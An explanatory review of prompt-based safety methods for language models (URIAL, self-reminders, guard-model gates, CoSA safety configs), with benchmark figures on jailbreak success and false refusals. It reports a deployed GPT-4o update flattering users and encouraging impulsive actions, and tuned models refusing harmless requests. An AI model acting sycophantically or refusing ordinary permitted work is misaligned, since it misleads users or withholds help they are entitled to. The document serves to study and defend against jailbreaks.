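# Prompt-based safety and its limits across situations, cultures and models

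## What alignment before decoding is

Pre-decoding alignment is a group of methods for making a language model's output safer, or closer to people's values, by acting on the model's input text without changing the model. A developer may rephrase the user's request, place written rules or worked examples in front of it, or run a separate detector that stops requests it classifies as dangerous. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, use the name for one of three groups of methods that need no further training. The other two are in-decoding methods, which adjust the model's calculations while it produces an answer, and post-decoding methods, which filter or correct the finished answer.

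Developers have practical reasons to work on the input instead of retraining the model. Retraining takes computing time and labelled data, and it can damage knowledge the model already had. Outsiders often cannot do it, because many companies sell access to a model without releasing it. A prompt takes minutes to change. It is much less clear how well such a change holds up on new kinds of request, in other cultures and on other models.

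### Changing the input or blocking it

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Decoding turns those probabilities into an answer. Software selects one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

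A base model has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It may answer a question, but it may also continue with five more questions, since its training documents contain both patterns. Further training on instructions and preferred answers produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chat products, and this is usually where a model learns to refuse. Anyone testing a safety prompt has to distinguish the two kinds of model, because much of the prompt's effect may come from refusals the model learned earlier. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, studied how the wording of refusals in training data affects a model, and they started from base versions of four models to limit this problem.

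The input usually begins with a system prompt, which is text from the developer or operator that tells the model how to behave. The user's request follows this text, which the user may never see. Anthropic explains in its published guidance for Claude models that operators are the companies and individuals who build products on the model, and that they typically communicate with it through the system prompt.

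Write $x$ for everything the model receives, $y$ for the answer and $\theta$ for the weights. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the input and on the tokens before it:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Training replaces $\theta$ with new weights. Someone who leaves $\theta$ alone and acts before decoding has two options. One is to replace $x$ with a changed input $T(x)$, so that the answer comes from $p_\theta(y \mid T(x))$. The other is to put a gate $g(x)$ in front of the model, which takes the value 1 for "block" and 0 for "let through". A blocked request never reaches the model, and the user receives a fixed refusal $r$. Put together:

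$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } g(x) = 1 \\ y \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid T(x)) & \text{if } g(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

The formula describes only a gate when $T(x) = x$, and only a changed input when $g(x) = 0$ for every request. Some systems use both. The system in *Safety Context Injection* (2026) assesses the request, refuses it if the risk is clearly high, and otherwise passes it on with added safety information.

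Papers do not always distinguish between modifying an input and filtering it. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, uses a single function to represent any step that does either. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, treat "input guard" and "input modification" as separate stages of a six-stage pipeline. Separating them is more useful here because they fail in different ways. A modified input still goes to the model, which can refuse it needlessly or answer it harmfully. A gate fully controls what happens to the requests it blocks but has no effect on the model's answers to the rest.

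### One question through the three families

Pan and colleagues describe pre-decoding methods as reformulating queries, appending examples or using detectors. Rewriting the query and adding rules or examples are both ways of choosing $T(x)$, while a detector supplies $g(x)$. Newer work on agents, which are models that act through tools, uses the same division. *INFUSE* (2026) groups its defences into steering through the context, rewriting content and classifying with an outside model.

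Asking which household cleaners are dangerous to mix is harmless but sensitive, and the facts are public. The Washington State Department of Health's *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners* explains that bleach and ammonia produce toxic gases called chloramines, and that bleach and acids produce chlorine gas. People do make the mistake of mixing them. The Alabama Department of Public Health's *Don't Mix Household Chemicals* (2025) gives the example of adding lemon juice to bleach to make the kitchen floor smell of citrus. Anthropic uses nearly the same question as a test case and imagines 1,000 different users sending it. A few might mean harm, but the answer gives them little help, and most are probably curious or asking for safety reasons. So Anthropic thinks it is probably fine to tell people what to keep apart and why, but it wants more hesitation over a request for step-by-step instructions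 for making the gas.

Suppose a user carelessly types "what cleaners make toxic gas together". A query-rewriting system sends this sentence to a rewriter, often a second, smaller language model, which might turn it into "Which common cleaning products are unsafe to combine, what happens if they come into contact, and how can I avoid it?" The main model receives only the new version and will probably answer it well. Among the systems in the survey, P-Aligner rewrites instructions according to principles fixed in advance, BPO adjusts prompts to suit how language models interpret their input, and PEARL paraphrases questions into wording that suits the model. The danger is that rewriting can change the meaning of a request. If the rewriter produces "How should I store cleaning products?", the user gets an answer to a different question. A rewriter can also make a malicious request look innocent.

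Rules and examples are added around the user's message, which stays unchanged. The operator of a home-care service might write in the system prompt that the assistant should answer household safety questions directly, name the dangerous combination and the reason, and decline to give procedures for producing a gas. The operator might then add two or three sample exchanges, such as a question about storing medicines with a good answer. The model's weights don't change. It continues from all this text, and its answer tends to follow the pattern of the examples. Steering a model this way is called in-context alignment, and its best-known form, URIAL, uses one system prompt and three examples. Other variants remind the model to respond responsibly, tell it to rank safety above helpfulness, or retrieve the applicable rules from a collection. CoSA supplies a safety config, a description of what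 one deployment allows and disallows. When these methods fail, the cause is the wording of the added text. A rule against "discussing toxic gases", written with poisoners in mind, could keep the worried parent from getting an answer.

A detector makes no attempt to improve the answer. In the usual design a guard model, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, computes a risk score $h(x)$, and the gate closes when the score reaches a threshold $\tau$:

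$$g(x) = 1 \text{ if } h(x) \geq \tau, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose the words "toxic gas" push the score for the cleaners question to 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the question goes through unchanged and the main model answers it as it would without the detector. With a threshold of 0.3, the user gets a refusal. Ready-made guard models include Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. *INFUSE* uses both to screen the material an agent reads. Each guard gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a piece of text contains an attempt to override instructions or inject malicious behaviour, and a fixed placeholder replaces any text it flags.

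The families overlap. Pan and colleagues list Token Highlighter among the detectors, but it also changes the input by weakening the influence of the critical tokens it finds in a suspicious request. All these methods add some delay, through a longer prompt or an extra model call.

### How researchers measure success

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial requests that obtain a harmful answer. If a tester sends 100 such requests and 12 obtain one, the rate is 12%. Luo and Han write it as

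$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\sum_{d} I(Q_d)}{|D|}$$

where $D$ is the set of harmful goals, $Q_d$ is the attempt on goal $d$, and $I$ is 1 if a judge, usually another language model, rules that the attempt succeeded.

Studies apply this formula differently. Suppose an attacker makes five attempts at each of ten harmful goals, and six attempts succeed, spread over four goals. The attack success rate is 12% if it is averaged over attempts, but 40% if one success is enough to count a goal as lost. Both figures are correct, so comparing one study's 12% with another's 40% does not show which defence works better. The judge also makes errors, and Luo and Han report that no judging strategy clearly matches human judgement best. Pan and colleagues use the complement, a defence success rate, so that higher is better.

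A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate needs to be read alongside the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses or blocks. A system that refuses 18 of 200 harmless requests has a false refusal rate of 9%. Test sets for this rate consist largely of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Kim and Kim contrast blowing up a house with blowing up a balloon, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer asking how to kill a Python process (a running program).

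After Kim and Kim trained the base model Llama-3.1-8B on safety answers that opened with a stock refusal, its false refusal rate was 61% on one test set of harmless look-alikes. The rate fell to 29% when the training answers kept the explanation but dropped the stock phrase. Both rates include partial refusals and overcautious answers. Pan and colleagues instead looked for refusal keywords. This cruder method could mistake a good answer to the cleaners question for a refusal, since the answer may well say that bleach and ammonia "cannot" go together.

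A gate with a low false refusal rate can still block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the gate blocks 95 of them along with 2% of the others. It then blocks 198 harmless requests, about two thirds of everything it blocks.

The generalisation gap is the difference between a method's score on familiar test items and its score on new ones. A detector that catches 96% of harmful requests resembling its training data and 71% of requests from elsewhere has a gap of 25 percentage points. A small gap doesn't prove that a method is good, since a detector that catches 60% of both has no gap. "New" can mean a new wording, a new type of harm, another language or, for a prompt, another model, and a method that handles one of these changes well can still fail on another.

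### What the survey found missing

Pan and colleagues attribute the weakness of pre-decoding methods to their reliance on a few examples or a manually written prompt. A model in training may see many thousands of cases of good and bad behaviour. Three examples in a prompt cannot cover that range, and Pan and colleagues expect such methods to struggle with unseen or harder requests. They note that adjustable safety configs address only variation in safety requirements, and that behaviour across other scenarios, cultures and models is still "underexplored". They are reporting a shortage of tests rather than evidence that the methods fail.

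In its comparison of method types, the survey marks detectors as able to generalise and both kinds of prompt method as unable to. The mark for detectors deserves some suspicion because it is based on a reading of the literature. The survey's own small experiment included one pre-decoding method, URIAL, and no input detector.

The question about models is ambiguous because the term "model-agnostic" has two senses. Pan and colleagues call pre-decoding methods model-agnostic in one passage and list "model-agnostic adaptability" among the underexplored matters in another, and both statements can be true. In the first sense, a method is model-agnostic if a developer can attach it to any model. Rewriters, rules and most detectors qualify because they work on text and need no access to $\theta$. In the second sense, the method must also be equally effective on every model, which being attachable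 doesn't guarantee. For example, the same system prompt might cut one model's attack success rate from 40% to 10% and another's from 12% to 11%.

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK* that a defence's gain is "not an intrinsic property" of the method, because it depends on the target model, the judge and the rest of the test set-up. This applies even to a detector that makes the same decision on a given request whichever model it protects, because blocking a request that the model would have refused anyway gains nothing. Pan and colleagues concede that a model must also be capable enough to respond to these methods, which may require earlier fine-tuning.

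Opinions differ on how much prompt-based safety depends on earlier training. The most optimistic view is that prompts and examples are enough, because a capable base model has already learned what it needs from its training text and a few well-chosen examples bring it out. Others think that written rules become dependable only after developers have trained the model to follow written safety policies, including policies that were not part of its training. A third view is that controlling the input cannot be enough, however good the prompt or the detector, because some harmful behaviour can be caught only while the model is producing its answer or afterwards.

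## The case that prompts and examples are enough

The optimistic view rests on what Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", the stage that produces a base model, and that alignment teaches the model which formats to use when it answers people.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained a 65-billion-parameter base model further on 1,000 examples. Most came from question-and-answer forums and how-to articles, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models from April 2023, and rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. They did the same in 65% of cases against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. The model also did better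 than a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples.

The safety results were weaker. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. It responded safely to only six of the ten prompts with malicious intent, and failed more often when the intent was implicit. Zhou and colleagues also changed the model's weights, so their result supports the idea that alignment needs little data but doesn't show that it needs no training.

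### Comparing base and tuned models token by token

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence by measuring how often a tuned model and its base model would choose different tokens.

Their procedure starts with the tuned model, which answers a question $x$ by taking its most probable token at every step. This gives an answer $y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_n$. At each position $t$ they hand the base model the question together with the tuned model's answer up to that point, and they list the base model's candidates for the next token in order of probability. The measure is the place of the tuned model's choice in that list:

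$$\eta_t = \text{rank of } y_t \text{ under } p_{\theta_{\text{base}}}(\,\cdot \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

If $\eta_t = 1$, the two models agree and the position is "unshifted". Ranks 2 and 3 are "marginal", because the base model could easily have produced that token too. Any rank beyond 3 is "shifted".

Lin and colleagues compared Llama-2-7b with its tuned version, Llama-2-7b-chat, on 1,000 questions. The base model's top-ranked token matched the tuned model's at 77.7% of positions, and the tuned model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. At that rate, a 200-token answer contains about 16 tokens that the base model would have been unlikely to produce. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

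One example is a question about who created Superman. After the words "two American comic book", the tuned model continued with "artists". The base model gave "writers" a probability of 58% and ranked "artists" third at 13%. Either continuation leads to a correct answer. The models mostly agreed on names, dates and other facts. The shifted tokens were largely stylistic, such as "Thank", "Here" and "However", and they clustered near the start of the answer.

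The frequently shifted tokens also included words such as "sorry" and "cannot", which matter for safety. A token count gives every token equal weight, but an early "sorry" can decide whether the rest of the answer is a refusal or a set of instructions. At each step of the comparison, the base model was also continuing text that the tuned model had written, so the 77.7% doesn't mean that the base model would write nearly the same answer on its own. Lin and colleagues conclude only that a base model behaves much like a tuned one once it has a suitable opening to continue from. A prompt might supply that opening.

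### Three examples and a system prompt

The URIAL prompt starts with a system prompt adapted from Llama-2-chat's. It describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, calls for well-structured and engaging answers, rules out harmful or false content even where it might be helpful, and allows the assistant to decline controversial topics.

Three questions with model answers follow: what are common types of renewable energy, how can a detective get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and how can the user torture a friend who stole money. The answer to the last is a sympathetic refusal that suggests talking to someone trusted or reporting the theft.

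Lin and colleagues "restyled" these answers. A plain answer to the energy question might only list sources such as solar and wind. The restyled one greets the user, gives a numbered list with a few sentences on each item, and closes by inviting further questions. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every request.

The evaluation used 1,000 test requests from existing collections. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT scored the answers to the other 200, which were malicious, only on safety. In the "plain template" rows below, a base model received only the question in a simple layout.

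| Model and method | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, plain template | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7b, examples retrieved for each request | 3.98 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| Llama-2-7b, URIAL with three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7b, URIAL with eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 | 4.37 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat (tuned) | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b, URIAL with three examples | 4.57 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
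| Mistral-7b-Instruct (tuned) | 4.36 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b, plain template | 3.70 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Llama-2-70b, URIAL with one example | 4.60 | 4.88 | 4.62 |
| Llama-2-70b, URIAL with three examples | 4.72 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat (tuned) | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

On the weakest base model, Llama-2-7b, URIAL scored slightly below the tuned version on average. It scored higher than the tuned versions on Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b, which Lin and colleagues describe as better pretrained. They therefore claim that URIAL can match or surpass tuning when the base model is strong. On safety alone, however, URIAL never beat the tuned Llama models, which both had perfect scores.

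The safety gains are still very large. A prompt of about a thousand tokens raised Llama-2-70b's safety score from 1.50 to 4.96, with no change to its weights. Lin and colleagues also tested a version whose only example was the renewable energy question. The model saw no example of a refusal and still scored 4.88, which suggests that the written rules produced much of the gain. Llama-2-7b reached only 2.17 when given examples chosen to resemble each request, but without the rules and the restyling.

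The scores may favour URIAL for two reasons. Lin and colleagues modelled their restyled answers on the way ChatGPT and similar models write, and then used GPT-4 and ChatGPT as judges, so a bias towards their own style could have raised URIAL's scores. They also applied a penalty on repeated text to the base models but not to the tuned ones. Their human evaluation partly answers the worry about the judges. On 100 random test items, people preferred URIAL on Mistral-7b in 20.0% of comparisons and the tuned model in 8.9%, and called the remaining 71.1% a tie. The results for Llama-2-70b were similar.

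Lin and colleagues also argue that tuning can make a model worse. Llama-2-70b-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, while the base model with URIAL offered ten. This is a single example, not a measured rate of false refusals. However, URIAL's high helpfulness scores rule out that it was safe only because it refused everything.

The URIAL paper limits its claim to "the scenarios covered by our evaluation" and does not recommend replacing tuning everywhere. According to the paper, coding, mathematics and agents that interact with an environment may still need tuning. A different set of three examples gave almost the same average score on Mistral-7b (4.64 against 4.63), but the paper left for later tests how well URIAL performs on harder or less familiar requests.

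### Reminding a tuned model

Most developers work with a model that someone has already tuned, so they need to know whether a prompt can make it safer. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) added only three sentences to the user's request. Two came before it and asked the model to be responsible and avoid harmful or misleading content, and the third came after it and repeated the reminder. The idea came from psychology, where people use reminders to keep to an intended behaviour.

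They tested it on jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a model's safety training. They combined 58 publicly available jailbreak prompts with 10 harmful instructions to make 580 requests, and ran each test five times. They had kept only jailbreak prompts that succeeded more than 20% of the time against ChatGPT without a defence. This makes the set demanding for ChatGPT, but it also means that success rates without a defence aren't quite comparable between ChatGPT and the other models.

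| Model | Attack success rate without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.21% | 19.34% |
| GPT-4 | 20.00% | 4.65% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 14.17% | 4.97% |
| Vicuna-13b | 86.69% | 69.62% |

For three of the models, a three-sentence reminder prevented roughly two thirds to three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. With the reminder, five of the ten harmful instructions never succeeded against GPT-4, but another still succeeded 14.6% of the time. Requests for misinformation were harder to stop than overtly harmful ones. The reminder worked better when it surrounded the request than when only its opening or closing part was used. It also held up fairly well against two attacks that Xie and colleagues designed to defeat it, but it reduced the success rate of a multi-step attempt to extract email addresses only from 93.2% to 80.0%.

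Self-reminders seemed to have little effect on ordinary use. ChatGPT's scores barely changed on summarising, translation and most language-understanding tests. The largest drop, from 72.90 to 69.03, was on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. These tasks contain few sensitive questions, so they are a weak test of whether the reminder causes needless refusals. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assess every kind of query, and that the reminder made ChatGPT talk more about its own responsibility, which users may find uninformative. They also expected their test set to need updating as models changed. Other researchers returned to self-reminders in 2026.

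The reminder prevented only about a fifth of the attacks that otherwise succeeded against Vicuna, which weakens the case that prompts are enough. Vicuna's developers had tuned it to follow instructions without much emphasis on values, and Xie and colleagues concluded that a reminder helps only if the model has already learned the values in question. This seems to conflict with the URIAL results, in which base models without any safety training scored nearly as well as tuned ones.

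The results probably conflict largely because the tests differ. Lin and colleagues also evaluated a smaller and slightly later version of Vicuna, which scored 4.60 out of 5 for safety without a URIAL prompt. Since 87% of jailbreaks succeed against a close relative of that model, a high score on their test is weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks. URIAL's safety results are best read as results about openly malicious requests. A defender of prompting could reply that Vicuna needed worked examples as well as a reminder, and neither team tested that combination.

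### Cheap, quick and usable from outside

Someone who doubts the superficial alignment hypothesis might still prefer prompts for practical reasons. A company with ten products can run one model with ten system prompts, and it can switch a product to new rules without storing another set of weights. Pan and colleagues list this flexibility among the advantages of methods that don't require training. Tuning can also damage a model's knowledge. Lin and colleagues cite some bad cases, including one in which instruction tuning cut a Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 42.5 to 30.3.

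Prompting's computing advantage over training has narrowed. Pan and colleagues note that newer techniques train a small add-on instead of the whole model, which takes much less computing but still requires data and access to the weights. A long prompt also adds computing, since the model has to process it with every request. URIAL limits this by using a fixed text, which a provider can process once and store.

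Prompting has its clearest advantage with closed models. Xie and colleagues' reminder requires only the ability to send text, so any developer who pays for access can use it. URIAL is harder to use with closed models than it looks, because it is meant for base models, and companies that sell access usually offer tuned ones.

An incident in April 2025 showed how quickly a developer can change a prompt. OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished the release on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt "to mitigate much of the negative impact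 quickly". On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took around 24 hours.

OpenAI did not publish the two prompts, but *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reproduces leaked versions. The old prompt included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one included instructions to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee at first blamed the original system prompt. Willison later added a correction saying OpenAI had confirmed that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause, and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround.

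OpenAI initially traced the problem to several training changes that had together weakened the reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. One was a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The episode supports the claim about speed, since OpenAI could change the prompt within hours of recognising the problem. It gives much less support to the claim that prompts are enough, because OpenAI replaced the model anyway and published no measurement of how far the new prompt had reduced the flattery. The new prompt also saved only about a day, because an older model was ready to go back into service. Retraining would have taken longer. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists changes to both training techniques and system prompts among its plans for preventing a repeat.

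### Who defends the view now

Pan and colleagues still cited URIAL's results in 2025 as a reason to take methods that require no training seriously, although the hypothesis behind URIAL had been criticized by then. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". They found that a handful of training examples gave a model the right style for mathematics and multi-step reasoning, but that its performance kept improving with many more. They also found that further training could help a model take in new knowledge. These findings don't settle the matter for safety, because the tests covered skills such as mathematics and coding.

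The hypothesis may hold up best for safety. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a tuned model's behaviour they could reproduce by adjusting only the last layer of the base model, the part that turns its internal calculations into token probabilities. This was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but a gap remained on mathematics and factual questions, and they concluded that alignment as a whole is more than superficial. The finding supports the optimistic view because it suggests that safe behaviour takes only a small change to a base model, although they changed the model's weights rather than its prompt.

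The most developed recent defence comes from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They think the argument has gone in circles because nobody defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", and they replace those words with a length. Take a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target with the model's help:

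$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta \,\}$$

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or new weights, so the definition puts all three on one scale. The hypothesis is that, with a pretrained model, many tasks need only a short program where they would otherwise need a very long one. Nobody can compute the exact minimum length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for the shortest programs they could find.

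Some of the programs were very short. Without help, the three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on a test of school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The definition also addresses Raghavendra and colleagues' argument. Because it includes the target score, a task can be easy to do well but very hard to do as well as possible.

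Vergara-Browne and colleagues defend the hypothesis more than they defend prompting. Prompts in the style of URIAL gave the best results only among the very shortest programs, where the gains were modest. Training on a small amount of data did better once longer programs were allowed. The base models needed programs of a little over a megabyte, far larger than a prompt like URIAL's, to get the best score on a test of instruction following. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test safety, and they avoid calling their models "aligned" so that readers won't confuse their subject with AI safety.

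On the same tests, models that had been through full post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, showed almost no further improvement with programs longer than about a kilobyte. Part of the effect may come from the post-training data, which included training material for both tests. But if the result holds more widely, post-training, which the optimistic view treats as dispensable, is what lets a short prompt bring out a model's best behaviour.

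## The case for training models to follow written safety policies

Other researchers agree that a written policy is the right way to control a model, but they think a model follows one reliably only after being trained to. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument most fully. Its framework, CoSA, trains a model to follow written safety policies that authorised people can rewrite at any time.

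One objection to giving every user the same safety rules is that users' needs differ. A video game studio may need violent dialogue, and someone who runs harassment training has to recognise discriminatory language, but a cautious general-purpose model may refuse to help either. Training a separate model for each customer would cost too much.

### Safety configs and their review

The written policy in CoSA is the safety config, which goes at the start of the system prompt. The config for a fictional game studio permits slurs, threats and graphic fights, including blood and dead bodies, but prohibits severed body parts.

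A config can permit harmful content as easily as it can forbid it, so CoSA includes a review. An authorised person at the customer, such as a safety expert, submits a config. The company that provides the model checks it, changes it where necessary and puts the approved version in the system prompt. The customer's users can use only this adapted version and cannot supply a config. Zhang and colleagues outline the review but do not test it, so their results don't show how often a bad config would get through.

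### How CoSAlign trains the model

CoSAlign, the training method in CoSA, automatically generates training examples in which the right answer depends on both the config and the request.

The method starts with a list of risks. Software groups the training prompts by similarity, a language model summarises the largest groups, and the researchers edit the summaries into eight categories, such as violence, privacy violations and financial crime. One category, "other harms", covers whatever is left.

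Each synthetic config allows some of these categories and forbids the rest. Eight categories give $2^8 = 256$ combinations, and ten hand-written templates turn them into 2,560 possible configs. CoSAlign pairs every training prompt with four combinations. One allows no risks, one allows only some of the risks the prompt involves, one allows all of them, and one matches them only partly or not at all. The model thus trains on the same request under configs that call for different answers.

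GPT-4o and a copy of GPT-4o with most of its refusals trained away then write several answers to each request. A GPT-4o judge lists the risks in each answer and decides whether it addresses the request. These judgements produce an error score:

$$\epsilon(y) = 0.1\,a(y) + 1\,u(y) + 3\,d(y)$$

Here $a(y)$ is the number of allowed risk categories in the answer, $d(y)$ is the number of disallowed ones, and $u(y)$ is 1 if the answer fails to address the request and 0 otherwise.

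Suppose a config allows violence and nothing else, and a user asks for a fight scene. A violent scene scores 0.1, a refusal scores 1, and a violent scene that adds racist abuse scores 3.1. CoSAlign pairs answers with different scores and trains the model to prefer the lower-scoring one, which must score below 3 to exclude disallowed content. This scoring makes a refusal worse than a useful answer that follows the rules, but much better than one that breaks them.

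The process produced 122,000 preference pairs from about 40,000 prompts. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to reproduce the preferred answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes each preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues held three risk categories (weapons, drugs and sexual content) out of the training data to test the model on kinds of configs it had not seen.

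### The CoSA-Score

To compare methods, they combine helpfulness and obedience to the config in one number. A judge gives each answer a helpfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1. It also gives a safety score $f$, which is 1 if the answer respects the config and −1 if it doesn't. With $N$ configs and $M$ test prompts for each, the average is

$$\text{CoSA-Score} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h_{ij}\,f_{ij}$$

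Four possible answers under the game studio's config show how it works:

| Answer | $h$ | $f$ | $h \times f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full battle scene within the rules | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| A thin battle scene within the rules | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| A refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A vivid battle scene with severed limbs | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 |

The products add up to 0.8, and averaging them gives a score of 0.2. The formula printed in the CoSA paper divides only by the number of configs, which would make this score 0.8. The main test set has 400 prompts per config, so that formula could give scores in the hundreds. Every score in the paper is below 1, so Zhang and colleagues must have averaged over prompts too. *Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the score as an average over all responses.

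A refusal scores zero whether or not it was justified, so a perfect score is impossible on a test with many forbidden requests. In the main test set, about 45% of the prompts for familiar configs are requests for only disallowed content. A model that refused all of these and answered the rest perfectly would score about 0.55. The same behavior would score about 0.69 on unseen configs.

### What the training added

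The main test, CoSAlign-Test, has 3,200 prompts and eight configs, five of a kind used in training and three that allow the held-out risks. GPT-4o judged the answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a tuned model that already refuses many risky requests:

| Method | CoSA-Score, seen configs | CoSA-Score, unseen configs | Helpful but unsafe, seen | Helpful but unsafe, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
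| Config in the prompt | 0.182 | 0.091 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Config and five examples | 0.217 | 0.141 | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| CoSAlign, first stage only | 0.238 | 0.189 | 17.2% | 15.8% |
| CoSAlign, both stages | 0.408 | 0.293 | 5.2% | 8.0% |

Training nearly doubled the score on seen configs and slightly more than doubled it on unseen ones. Adding more examples to the Llama models' prompts would not have closed the gap, because the gains faded at about 15 examples.

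Prompting lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.281 to 0.251 with in-context alignment (apparently the config without examples) and to 0.222 with five examples. Zhang and colleagues believe that OpenAI had trained this model to give system prompts priority over users' messages. If so, general training to obey the system prompt did not teach it to use the permissions in a safety config. Examples seem to have made the larger GPT-4o more cautious. Five examples cut its share of helpful and safe answers on seen configs from 32.8% to 28.9%, while its share of helpful but unsafe answers barely changed.

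CoSAlign's advantage comes from answering more often. On seen configs, the share of helpful and safe answers rose from 28.6% for the untrained model with five examples to 52.0% for CoSAlign, but the share of helpful and unsafe answers also rose, from 1.8% to 5.2%. On unseen configs, the helpful and unsafe share rose from 3.0% to 8.0%. Under the CoSA-Score, an extra helpful and safe answer cancels out an extra helpful and unsafe one, which may suit a game studio. A customer who cares mainly about avoiding disallowed content could reasonably choose the untrained model.

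The second stage of training strongly affects this trade-off. Without it, 17.2% of answers were helpful but unsafe. Zhang and colleagues could apply only the first stage to GPT-4o because OpenAI's public fine-tuning service did not offer full preference training. GPT-4o's score on seen configs rose from 0.264 to 0.361, but helpful but unsafe answers also rose, from 0.8% to 13.3%.

Learning to follow written safety policies also seems to require a substantial change to the weights. When the researchers trained only a small add-on in both stages, the score on seen configs reached 0.280, compared with 0.408 for full training. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that safe behaviour needs only a superficial adjustment, although following a changeable policy is harder than refusing openly malicious requests. Full training did little harm to performance on other tests. The model's average on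 four tests of general ability fell from 75.2 to 74.3, and its average on four ordinary safety tests stayed at 98.7.

### Configs written by people

All the configs in CoSAlign-Test, even the unseen ones, come from templates, so the test doesn't measure whether the model can follow a policy that a company wrote for itself. Zhang and colleagues built CoSApien to measure this. Two professional red-teamers, people who test systems by trying to make them misbehave, drafted ten scenarios, which the team reduced to five. Each has a detailed config and 40 prompts. Besides the game studio, the scenarios include a public prosecutor's office and a publisher of books for Arab and Islamic regions.

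One person rated all the answers. CoSAlign scored 0.597, with 77.0% of its answers helpful and safe and 8.0% helpful but unsafe. The comparison model, a more lightly tuned Llama-3.1-8B with five examples in its prompt, scored 0.363, with 23.5% of its answers helpful but unsafe. When the publisher's config ruled out alcohol and a user asked for a story about someone opening a bar, the comparison model wrote about beer and wine, while CoSAlign's character served juice, coffee and tea.

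When a human replaced its unsafe answers with refusals, the comparison model scored 0.580, just 0.017 below CoSAlign. That difference is too small to mean much with 200 prompts and one rater. But no company can have a person check every answer, and the comparison model scored only 0.402 when it filtered its own answers.

CoSAlign made most of its mistakes on requests that a config allows only in part, such as a prompt asking for both a duel and a sex scene when the config permits only violence. CoSApien has only 21 such prompts, so the error rate is uncertain. On CoSAlign-Test, disallowed content appeared most often in the "other harms" category, probably because that category groups rare and dissimilar risks. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a user could try to alter the config through a message, and that a config cannot express norms that nobody has put into words.

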